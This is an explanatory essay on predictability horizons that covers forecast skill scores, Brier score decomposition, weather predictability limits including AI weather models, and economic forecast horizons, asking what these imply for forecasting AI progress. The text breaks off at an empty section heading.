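# Is there a measurable predictability horizon for AI progress?

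## What is a predictability horizon and how is it measured?

A predictability horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts of a quantity are still more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the quantity's historical average. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Meteorologists have long used predictability horizons, and economists adopted the concept from them. The concept also applies to any other quantity that people forecast repeatedly and later observe.

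Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often assume such a horizon without measuring it. In *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, compared prediction to looking into fog, saying that people see clearly for a year or two and have "no idea" beyond that. By contrast, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasts of AI's technical progress mostly held up, while forecasts of the politics and culture around it mostly did not. Both claims are about how far ahead people can forecast something, so in principle they can be checked.

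The check needs a baseline, meaning a cheap rival forecast that takes no insight to produce. Common baselines are "no change from today", the historical average (meteorologists call it climatology) and a continuation of the recent trend. Skill is the improvement over the baseline, usually as a fraction:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains in its guide for meteorologists that forecasts are compared with a baseline because some weather is easier to forecast. Anyone can correctly forecast clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, but doing so earns almost no skill because the historical average would also be right.

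Measuring skill requires forecasts with known outcomes. Where too few exist, researchers make hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates that use only the data available before those dates. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, did this with American and Canadian economic data from 1969 to 2004, fitting their models on the first half and then forecasting through the second. Hindcasts tend to slightly overstate a method's skill, because whoever picks the method has already lived through the period being forecast.

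### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts about AI and other subjects are probabilities of yes-or-no events. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

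Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under many scoring schemes at the time, forecasters could do better by hedging than by reporting their honest opinion. Brier's score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Brier's own example had ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern value. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill against that baseline was 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. But nobody knows beforehand that it will rain three times in ten. A forecaster who relied on older records and forecast 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The gap between the two baselines is small here, but it grows when the past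 average differs more from the average of the period being forecast.

A single score hides *why* a set of forecasts did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts, and Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through a case with 64 forecasts, of which 30 came true:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
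|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |

The Brier score of the whole set is 0.199, and it breaks up as

0.199 = 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249

The 0.012 measures miscalibration. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and the table shows where it fails: two of the eight events that the forecaster called impossible took place. To get the number, take the squared gap between stated probability and actual share in each row, and average the gaps with each row weighted by its number of forecasts. (Meteorologists call this part "reliability", confusingly, since a high value is bad.)

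The 0.061 is resolution, the extent to which the forecaster sorted likely events from unlikely ones. It is the same kind of weighted average, but of the squared gaps between each row's share and the overall share of 30 in 64. It is subtracted because better sorting lowers the score. The 0.249 is uncertainty, which depends only on the events. It equals the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, and it is highest when half the events happen.

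Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses each of these parts as either a Brier score or a difference between two Brier scores. Uncertainty is the score of a baseline forecast that always states the overall share. Miscalibration is the improvement in the score, here from 0.199 to 0.188, when each stated probability in the table is replaced with the share that came true. Resolution is the difference between the scores of this recalibrated forecast and the baseline. Kolassa's forecaster therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.199/0.249, or 0.20, and would have had a skill of about 0.25 after recalibration.

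### How skill fades with lead time

For a quantity such as temperature or output growth, the usual measure compares the variance of the forecast errors with the variance of the quantity itself, variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

R²(h) = 1 − (variance of forecast errors at lead time h) / (variance of the quantity)

This is skill with the historical average as its baseline, provided the forecasts are not systematically too high or too low. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses it to define the horizon as the last lead time before the mean squared forecast error first equals or exceeds the variance of the quantity being forecast. This is the last lead time at which skill is above zero. Researchers can also set a higher threshold and take the last lead time at which skill exceeds it.

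A simple case shows how the decay works. Take a quantity that wanders around a fixed average. Each period it keeps a share *a* of its current deviation and receives a fresh random shock. If it now stands 10 units above average and *a* is 0.9, the best forecast is 9 above average for the next period, 8.1 for the one after, and a^h times 10 for h periods ahead. The forecast slides back to the average, while the shocks that nobody could foresee pile up. By period h those shocks account for a fraction 1 − a^(2h) of the quantity's total variance. What remains is the skill:

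R²(h) = a^(2h)

With a = 0.9, skill is 0.81 one period ahead, 0.35 at five periods and 0.12 at ten, and it drops below 0.10 at the 11th. With a = 0.5, skill is 0.25 one period ahead and 0.06 at two. Both quantities follow the same kind of law, and both forecasters are as good as possible, but the first quantity has a horizon roughly ten times as long because its deviations last longer.

The formula needs a quantity with a fixed average and a finite variance, and plenty of interesting quantities have neither. Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, get around this by comparing a short-run forecast with a long-run forecast of the same series:

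P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss at lead time j) / (expected loss at lead time k), with j shorter than k

"Loss" here is any penalty that grows with the size of the error, such as squared error, and it may penalize overshooting more than undershooting. P reduces to R² when the quantity has a fixed average, the loss is squared error, and k is very long.

Their measure still works for a random walk, a quantity that changes by a new random step each period and has no tendency to return to an average. Squared forecast errors then grow in proportion to the lead time j, so P = 1 − j/k. With k set at 40 periods, predictability is 0.975 one period ahead and 0.5 at twenty. But the best possible forecast of a random walk is "no change", so its skill against a no-change baseline is zero at every lead time. P compares a forecast's error at a short lead time with its error at a long one, so it can be high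 even when the forecast is no better than the baseline.

### The choices behind a horizon

Any published horizon depends on the choice of quantity, baseline, threshold and forecaster. Changing one of these can move the horizon from zero to infinity, so they matter when interpreting a horizon quoted for a whole field.

A predictability horizon depends on the quantity being forecast. Diebold and Kilian applied their measure of predictability to American investment spending, using forecasts 40 quarters ahead as the long-run comparison. For total private investment, predictability was close to 80% at one quarter, 20% at one year and essentially zero beyond two years. Changes in business inventories became virtually unpredictable after one year, while the predictability of investment in structures was still above 20% after five years. A single horizon for investment would have misdescribed most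 of its components.

The measured horizon also depends on the form in which a quantity is expressed. Galbraith and Tkacz give the example of inflation, which can be measured over a month or over a year. Annual inflation in June and annual inflation in July share eleven of their twelve months, so most of the price changes in July's figure are already known when June's is published. The annual rate will therefore usually look more predictable, even though nobody knows any more about future prices. Removing a smooth trend can make a series look less predictable, because the slow-moving part is often the easy part to forecast. Such differences are part of why economists' horizons for growth disagree. The spacing of the data also matters. Galbraith (1999) warns in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* that a horizon of one period in annual data does not imply a horizon of twelve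 in monthly data.

The choice of baseline can distort measured skill more than any of this. Siegert compared spring forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 with two baselines, using a relative of the Brier score that works for quantities. The forecasts scored 0.138 kelvin, where lower is again better. A baseline drawn from the whole historical record scored 0.215, which gives the forecasts a skill of 0.36. But European summers were warming, and a baseline based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179, which lowers the skill to 0.23. More than a third of the forecasts' apparent skill had come from using a baseline that ignored the warming.

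With steady growth the effect becomes extreme. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity rises by g a year on average, and each year also brings a random shock of typical size s that never washes out. The best forecast continues the trend. After h years its mean squared error is hs², the accumulated shocks. A no-change forecast suffers the same shocks and misses the growth too, so its mean squared error is hs² + h²g². The skill of the trend forecast against "no change" comes to

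h / (h + s²/g²)

and this *rises* with lead time. If a typical shock is as large as a typical year's growth, skill is 0.5 at one year and 0.91 at ten, and the horizon never arrives. Now take the continued trend as the baseline. The same forecasts have a skill of exactly zero at every lead time, because they are the baseline. To beat it, a forecaster would have to know something about when growth will speed up or slow down.

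The skill score of 0.91 also makes the forecast sound more accurate than it is. If the quantity doubles in an average year and a typical yearly shock adds or removes one doubling, the ten-year forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about nine. Its skill is high only because it is measured against a forecast of "no change", which misses by a factor of about a thousand.

The historical average is also an unreliable baseline for a quantity that keeps growing. The variance of such a series increases with the length of the record, so R²(h) can drift towards 1 almost regardless of how accurate the forecasts are. Breitung and Knüppel address this by running the test on changes instead of levels. For a growing quantity, that comes close to using the continued trend as the baseline.

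The choice of skill threshold changes the horizon considerably. Galbraith and Tkacz report horizons for skill levels of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 as well as for zero. In the example with a = 0.9, the first three thresholds give horizons of 10, 14 and 18 periods. A threshold of zero gives no horizon, because skill, a^(2h), never reaches zero. Real forecasters' skill does reach zero, because they have to estimate *a* from limited data, and at long lead times their estimation errors outweigh the little information that is left. In one of Galbraith's simulations, skill at 20 periods was −0.009 with 100 past observations and −0.0002 with 400.

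Sampling error also makes the horizon hard to measure. Breitung and Knüppel test each lead time in turn, starting from one period, and stop at the first where they can no longer reject the hypothesis that the forecasts contain no information. With few outcomes, the test may stop at a lead time where the forecasts do contain information, so a short measured horizon can result from a short record.

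Two limits determine how far ahead a forecaster can predict. The intrinsic limit is the horizon that the system imposes on every forecaster, however good. The practical limit is how far forecasters can see with present data and methods. Diebold and Kilian illustrate the intrinsic limit with pure random noise around zero. The best forecast is always zero, so the outcomes look nothing like the forecasts even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

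Researchers can estimate an intrinsic limit if they have a good model of the system. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for ecology. Researchers run the same model many times from slightly different starting points and find the lead time at which the runs have spread too far apart to be informative. This method uses no observations and assumes the model is perfect, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as the model. For the atmosphere, such estimates give a limit of around two weeks. Comparing the model's forecasts with observations gives its practical horizon, which is normally shorter.

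Without a trusted model, researchers can measure only the practical limit. Galbraith and Tkacz tried to push theirs out as far as possible. They compared simple models that use only a series' own past, models that condense many other series into a few factors, and averages of the two, and looked for the longest horizon that any of them reached. That horizon still depends on the methods and data of the time, and a better method might forecast further ahead.

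### What "worthless" can mean

A person who calls long-range forecasts worthless may mean that the forecasts have no skill, that their probabilities are badly calibrated, or that they are useless for making decisions. Forecasts can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

A forecaster who gave each of Kolassa's 64 events a probability of 0.47 would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 47% of the events came true, but would have zero resolution and zero skill. This forecaster would know nothing beyond the average but wouldn't claim to, which has some value in a field full of confident predictions.

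Conversely, R²(h) can be zero even when forecasts are informative. Suppose a forecaster makes the best forecasts the available information allows, but then doubles each predicted deviation from the average out of overconfidence. The mean squared error then equals the variance of the quantity, so R²(h) is zero and the forecasts score no better than the historical average. Yet halving the predicted deviations would recover all the information. Breitung and Knüppel's other test, which uses the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, can detect this information because doubling every deviation doesn't change the correlation. It is therefore worth checking for exaggeration before concluding that a forecaster has reached a horizon.

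Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. Murphy also held that forecasts gain value only by influencing decisions (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). A model may predict scattered thunderstorms in the right region but put every storm in the wrong spot. The WWRP/WGNE group points out that this forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, though it could be very valuable to someone writing the public forecast for that region. The acceptable error also depends on the user. Wesselkamp and colleagues note that a margin of 2°C may be fine for general use but too wide for a farmer whose crop depends on it.

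Meteorologists have a simple way to work out who benefits from a forecast. Let C be the cost of taking precautions and L the loss they would prevent. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather centre, a user gains most by acting whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Suppose a damaging event happens in 30% of years, and a forecaster gives well-calibrated probabilities that range from 20% to 40%. These forecasts have some skill, but they are useless to a user whose precautions cost 10% of the loss, because every forecast is above 10% and the user would take precautions every year anyway. A user whose precautions cost 30% of the loss would save money by acting only in years when the forecast is above 30%. If the forecaster had no skill and could only repeat "30%" every year, the first user would still know to take precautions.

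## Why do weather forecasts lose skill within weeks?

Weather forecasts lose skill because small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's current state grow until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random weather map from the same season. Every forecast starts with such errors because stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. The errors grow because two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart until they no longer resemble each other. Scientists call this chaos, and it can happen even when the physical laws contain no randomness.

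### How an error grows

A short equation for this growth comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*. Let E be the typical size of the error, scaled so that E = 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated weather maps. Then the error grows at the rate

dE/dt = aE(1 − E)

While E is small, the factor in brackets has little effect and the error doubles about every 0.69/a days. As E approaches 1, the growth stalls because the two maps are already almost unrelated and can't diverge much further.

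Lorenz estimated the doubling time from 100 days of forecasts that ECMWF, the European weather centre, had made in the winter of 1980–81. For each date there were ten forecasts, made one to ten days ahead. Lorenz measured how much they differed in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometers up, which meteorologists use to map the large-scale flow. All the forecasts came from the same model, so faults in the model could not explain why the differences grew. The differences ranged from 25 meters to a ceiling of about 110, and the equation Lorenz fitted to them gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. Earlier, cruder models had given three to five days.

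Forecasts diverged from the actual weather about twice as fast as they diverged from each other. Lorenz judged from this difference that better models could eventually make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

Suppose the doubling time is 2.5 days and a forecast is useful until E reaches one half. With an initial error of 3%, the forecast stays useful for 12.5 days. Halving the initial error extends that to 15.1 days, and halving it again extends it to 17.6. Each halving adds about one doubling time, so extending the lead time by equal steps requires reducing the initial error by equal factors. Those improvements are expensive, but under this equation, forecasters with good enough instruments could reach any lead time they liked.

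### Why better data buys less and less

The equation overestimates how long forecasts keep their skill because the models behind it left out small motions. Weather includes thunderstorms and gusts as well as pressure systems thousands of kilometers across, and errors in the small motions double in hours or minutes. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes how these errors spread. Errors in the smallest motions reach their maximum size within a fraction of a day. Small motions affect larger ones, so after about a day the large-scale temperatures are off by about a degree and the winds by about a meter per second, even if the forecaster knew the large-scale conditions perfectly at the start. These errors then double every three days, as they would if they had been present from the beginning.

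*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that some systems have a finite horizon that forecasts cannot pass, however small the initial error, because observing each smaller scale adds less lead time. Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from mid-sized weather systems to the largest ones, 2.5 days to reach the mid-sized systems from the next size down, 1.25 days from the size below that, and so on. Each time forecasters observe one size smaller, they gain half as much lead time as they did the time before, so the total never passes ten days. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz used "the butterfly effect" to mean this finite barrier, and not merely the sensitivity to small differences that most people take the phrase to mean.

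Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, capture the effect by adding one term to the growth equation:

dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E)

Here b is the rate at which small motions feed error into large ones. Even if the initial error is zero, the error starts growing at rate b. The table compares the two equations, again with a doubling time of 2.5 days, and with b set for illustration at 0.005 a day:

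| Initial error | Useful days, steady doubling only | Useful days, with small-scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| 1.5% | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.75% | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| 0.3% | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| 0 | no limit | 14.4 |

When small-scale errors are included, halving the error in the initial data extends forecast skill by 1.4 days, and halving it again adds 0.9 days. After a tenfold reduction in that error, perfect data would add only about half a day more.

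Whether the real atmosphere has such a barrier depends on how much energy its small motions carry. If they carry little enough, errors no longer double faster at smaller scales and the barrier may vanish. Lorenz's 1969 model is a weak guide here. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) gives the main objection, which is that the model's equations describe two-dimensional flow while the results it is known for assume a lot of energy at small scales. It is also unclear how much small-scale errors matter to forecasts at present. When Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors often spoil a forecast before errors at the smallest scales have had time to spread to larger ones.

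### Where "two weeks" comes from

The two-week figure comes from *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), a National Research Council report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024), Charney's group used the first computer models of the global atmosphere, settled on a doubling time of five days for forecast errors, and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

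The evidence for a two-week limit was mixed. In one set of runs, forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the error the group introduced. Another model spent its first 30 days in a nearly periodic pattern that did not much resemble real weather. In other estimates from the 1960s, Lorenz suggested perhaps three weeks and the modeler Joseph Smagorinsky at least three. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two-week limit is an empirical regularity and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The limit was a reasonable extrapolation from early models, but physics does not dictate it.

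Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with ECMWF's far better model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 kilometers wide. For six start dates in December 2015 and June 2016, they ran sets of ten forecasts from slightly different initial states. When those states differed by as much as the uncertainty in present-day measurements, the forecasts became as different as randomly chosen weather maps after 10 to 12 days. With differences a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Cutting the initial error tenfold therefore added three to five days, well short of the eight that the table gives for steadily doubling errors. Halving the error would add about two days. By their fitted equation, improvements beyond the tenfold cut might add only hours.

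These results come from comparing a model with itself, so they are only as trustworthy as the model, and they rest on few dates. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, which led to a published *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). However, a single pair of ten-day runs with an American model, using 3-kilometer cells, showed much the same error growth.

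### How far ahead forecasts reach today

Meteorologists usually measure the practical limit with the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation, across the map, between the forecast and observed departures from the normal weather for that time of year. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. That threshold is stricter than requiring any skill at all. If the forecast departures are as large on average as the observed ones, skill against the historical average is twice the correlation minus one, so skill is 0.2 at a correlation of 0.6 and zero at 0.5.

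By this standard, according to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about seven days in the late 1980s and about ten by 2019. That gain, one day per decade, is close to the improvement Lorenz had thought possible in 1982. Hurricane track forecasts also improved. The average five-day error for Atlantic storms in 2016 was smaller than the two-day error in 1990.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that skill rose more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, after upgrades to the forecasting system in late 2024. ECMWF now also runs an AI system, which learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes instead of solving the physical equations. In slides for an ECMWF meeting, Haiden (2026) puts the average improvement in physics-based forecasts of surface temperature at about 1% a year, and the additional skill from the AI system at 10–15%.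 The AI system therefore improved surface temperature forecasts by as much as a decade or more of progress at the average rate.

### Have AI models broken the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim (2026) make a much larger claim in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They searched for initial states from which GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, would produce accurate forecasts. For each start time, they ran the model forward from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated how much each input had contributed to the error, adjusted the inputs slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods.

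They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the standard initial states, and the smallest reduction was 77%. To test longer forecasts, they took 61 of the start times, switched to higher-precision arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

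Vonich and Hakim found these initial states by using the weather that followed, so the runs are neither forecasts nor true hindcasts. They show that GraphCast can track a month of real weather from some initial states, but, as Vonich and Hakim stress, nobody knows how to find such a state in advance. A forecaster could most easily apply the average of all their adjustments beforehand, but adding it to the standard initial states cut the error by only 1–2%.

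The precision required is also very high. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day from the third day on. At that rate, a sufficiently small error would grow by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, between day 3 and day 27.

Vonich and Hakim also fed the adjusted initial states into a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. The improvement peaked at 21% for forecasts four days ahead, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range, and some forecasts got worse. Some of the gap has a technical cause, since Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted input and works on a finer grid. But the gap also suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because correcting measurement errors should have helped any good model.

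Even so, the two researchers think the result challenges the old theory. They argue that if small-scale errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no forecast could track the real weather for a month, whatever its initial state, so small motions may affect large ones only weakly. This inference is less certain than the result, because a procedure given the outcome can build into the initial state the later effects of disturbances that no instrument could have detected at the time.

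*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In physics-based models, the smaller the initial difference between two runs, the faster it grows at first, because the smallest motions amplify it. AI weather models do not behave this way, which the researchers attribute to training data that omit small and fast motions. They tested this on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid early error growth, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the network trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times.

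Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version, run on its own, stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days. The one-hour version stayed above it for only 2.0 days, and its errors spread from small scales to large ones much as they do in physics-based models. This is suggestive, but the one-hour version also takes its own output as input 24 times per forecast day, so some of the lost lead time may come from accumulated mistakes. It also produces small-scale variation that is barely present in the real data. The researchers do not claim that it shows the true butterfly effect.

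Their finding means that the absence of explosive small-scale growth in GraphCast is weak evidence about the atmosphere, because the model's training data did not include the motions that would cause such growth. The finding does not refute Vonich and Hakim, who checked their runs against real weather. The intrinsic limit is now less certain than it seemed a few years ago, but the practical limit for a single forecast of the large-scale flow is still around ten days.

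### What stays predictable for longer

Forecasts keep their skill longer for large weather features than for small ones. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues with nearly perfect initial states, forecasts lost all skill within 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometers, within 5 days for those under 400, and within 10 days for those under 1,000. A forecaster can therefore know that a storm system will cross a region next week without knowing which towns will get thunderstorms.

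Averages over time also stay predictable for longer, provided something slow influences the weather. Lorenz's main example in 1975 was sea surface temperature, which changes far more slowly than the temperature of the air above it. Suppose the sea typically makes a whole season 0.5°C warmer or cooler, while the temperature on any given day varies by 4°C for other reasons. Someone who knows the sea's effect exactly can explain 0.25/(0.25 + 16) of the variance in a single day's temperature, which is under 2%. But a 90-day season contains perhaps 18 independent spells of weather, which largely cancel out in the seasonal average. Averaging cuts the unexplained variance from 16 to about 0.9, so the same knowledge explains 22% of the variance in the season's average temperature.

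The best-known slow influence is the swing in tropical Pacific temperatures between a warm phase, El Niño, and a cool one, La Niña. ECMWF reported in its 2025 evaluation that its seasonal forecasts did well at predicting the 2024 change from El Niño to La Niña, and then to neutral conditions. It also reported that forecasts made several weeks ahead showed growing skill against a no-change baseline.

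Some forecasts do not depend on the initial state. July in Paris will be warmer than January because the sun will be higher, regardless of any error in today's weather map. Lorenz distinguished forecasts that start from the present state of the climate from forecasts of how its statistics would respond to a change in an outside influence, or forcing, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Error growth does not limit the second kind, because it predicts the range of weather to expect rather than the order in which it arrives.

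A calculation of what doubled carbon dioxide would do can forecast the actual climate only if someone also forecasts carbon dioxide levels, which depend on human decisions. The model must also remain accurate in conditions that nobody has observed. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, regard this second requirement as the central difficulty in using AI for climate projections. AI weather models can already do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that were absent from their training data, and past observations alone look insufficient for learning how the climate responds to new forcings.

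### What could carry over to AI progress

The two-week figure has no bearing on AI. Meteorologists could estimate it because they know the atmosphere's equations well enough to simulate the same weather twice from slightly different starting points. Nobody has equations for AI development, so nobody can run the same test on it, and we don't know whether small disturbances in the field grow exponentially, die out or cancel each other. Anyone who argues that chaos limits AI forecasts would need evidence of exponential growth in such disturbances.

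Weather also stays within a fairly stable range, which limits how large forecast errors can get. Quantities such as the computing power used to train AI systems have grown far outside their past range, so errors in forecasting them can keep growing.

AI forecasts are also much harder to test than weather forecasts. Vonich and Hakim could draw 732 start times from a single year, and a weather centre can check its ten-day forecasts within two weeks. AI has only one history to test against, and a five-year forecast made in late 2021 is only now reaching its target date.

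In AI, as in weather, coarse quantities may well be predictable further ahead than details. Total spending on AI, or average performance across many tests, could remain predictable at lead times where the ranking of companies or the release date of a particular product is not. As with the weather, this requires the details to cancel out and something slow to drive the total. The effects of a law or invention that affected every company at once would not cancel out.

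Forecasts from forcing may also have a counterpart in AI. If the abilities of AI systems respond regularly to computing power and money, a forecaster could project those abilities without following each laboratory's work. Like a climate modeler, that forecaster would have to predict the inputs as well as the response, and trust the relationship beyond the observed range.

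## How far ahead can the economy be forecast?

Professional forecasts of quarterly economic growth are no more accurate than simply predicting the average growth rate beyond about two quarters ahead. Inflation and trade balances can look predictable for years, though this depends heavily on how economists express them. Simple models can give realistic ranges for average growth over 10 or even 25 years, but they cannot predict which years will be good or bad. In one way, the economy is a closer comparison for AI than the weather is, because the economy and AI both depend on people who react to news.

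### How long forecasts beat the average

Consensus Economics regularly surveys research institutes and other professional forecasters and publishes their average forecast. Breitung and Knüppel used these averages for the G7 countries and the euro area, with up to 79 quarters of forecasts and outcomes between 1996 and 2016. Their procedure, described in the first section, tests each lead time and stops at the first where the forecasts no longer beat the average outcome by more than chance would explain. They applied it to lead times from the current quarter, for which official figures were not yet out, to six quarters ahead. They then repeated the procedure with their second test, which uses the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

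For quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output, the median horizon across the eight economies was 1.5 quarters by the first test and 2 by the second. For household spending, it was 0.5 quarters by the first test and 3 by the second. Breitung and Knüppel suspect that the spending forecasts contained real information but were persistently too high or too low, an error that doesn't count against a forecast in the second test.

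The procedure's baseline is hard to beat because it is the average over the same years that the forecasts cover, which nobody knew beforehand. The procedure also tends to underestimate the horizon when there is little data. In simulations of a quantity that was in principle predictable for at least four periods, it found this in at most 3% of runs, even with 100 outcomes. It most often estimated a horizon of one period. The estimate of two quarters may therefore be too low.

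Galbraith and Tkacz got a similar answer using statistical models instead of surveys. In both the United States and Canada, the best model's skill at forecasting quarterly GDP growth stayed above 0.05 for only one quarter and above 0.02 for only two. Monthly industrial production in the United States was predictable for a month at most. By contrast, skill at forecasting the trade balance as a share of GDP stayed at or above 0.10 for 15 quarters. For inflation, it stayed at or above that level for 36 months, the longest lead time they tried.

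They warn that the result may overstate how far ahead inflation can be forecast. If average inflation shifted during the period, a model that only captured the shift would appear skilled when compared with a fixed average, just as forecasts of European summers did when the baseline ignored warming. Forecasts of *changes* in inflation would have a very short horizon.

Researchers often forecast well past these limits. In a sample of about eighty published studies, Galbraith and Tkacz found that the typical study of American GDP included forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, and one included forecasts up to forty quarters ahead.

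### Why eighteen months and two quarters can agree

In *How far ahead can we forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri reported what sounds like a much longer horizon. They concluded that forecasts of annual GDP growth had little value more than 18 months ahead. They studied Consensus forecasts for 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004. Forecasters first predicted each year's growth 24 months before the year ended, then updated their predictions every month. Over the first six months the predictions hardly changed, and in most countries they got no more accurate.

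However, 18 months before the end of a year is only six months before it starts. Annual growth compares a year's average output with the previous year's, so it partly reflects growth in quarters before the target year. It is roughly a weighted sum of growth in seven quarters, from the second quarter of the previous year to the last quarter of the target year, with weights in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1.

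Suppose quarterly growth is pure noise, and a forecaster knows only the quarters that have already ended. The variance that this forecaster can explain depends on the squares of the weights:

| Months until the target year ends | Quarters already over, out of 7 | Skill against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.98 |

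So someone who could not forecast even the next quarter would start to show skill at forecasting annual growth about 18 months before the end of the year. In most countries, the real forecasts improved fastest between 13 and 10 months before the end of the year, close to where the values in the table rise fastest. An 18-month horizon for annual growth is therefore compatible with a horizon of two quarters or less for quarterly growth.

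Year-on-year rates overlap in the same way, as the first section showed for annual inflation. Each is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, so even if quarterly inflation were pure noise, forecasts of the year-on-year rate would have a skill of 0.75 for the first unpublished quarter, 0.50 for the second and 0.25 for the third.

Breitung and Knüppel's median horizon for year-on-year inflation was three quarters, about what a forecaster would reach by knowing most of the current quarter and nothing about later ones. In the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), they conclude that quarterly inflation may be predictable only for the current quarter. They also note that Galbraith and Tkacz's horizon for GDP growth lengthens from one quarter to about four when growth is measured year-on-year. A September forecast of an AI company's annual revenue has the same advantage, because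 much of the year it covers has already passed.

The baseline matters here too. Isiklar and Lahiri also compared the forecasts with a no-change baseline, which assumes that growth will be the same as in the previous year. American, Canadian, Danish and German forecasts beat it 24 months before the end of the year, while Irish forecasts did not beat it until 10 months before. But this baseline has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows the previous year's growth 24 months ahead. When Isiklar and Lahiri instead used growth from two years earlier or a ten-year average, most of the forecasts beat the baseline at every lead time.

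Some events are predictable because someone has announced them. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes in Japan's sales tax, which the government usually announces well in advance. When they put those periods back, the horizon for Japanese inflation rose from three or four quarters to at least six.

### How the errors level off

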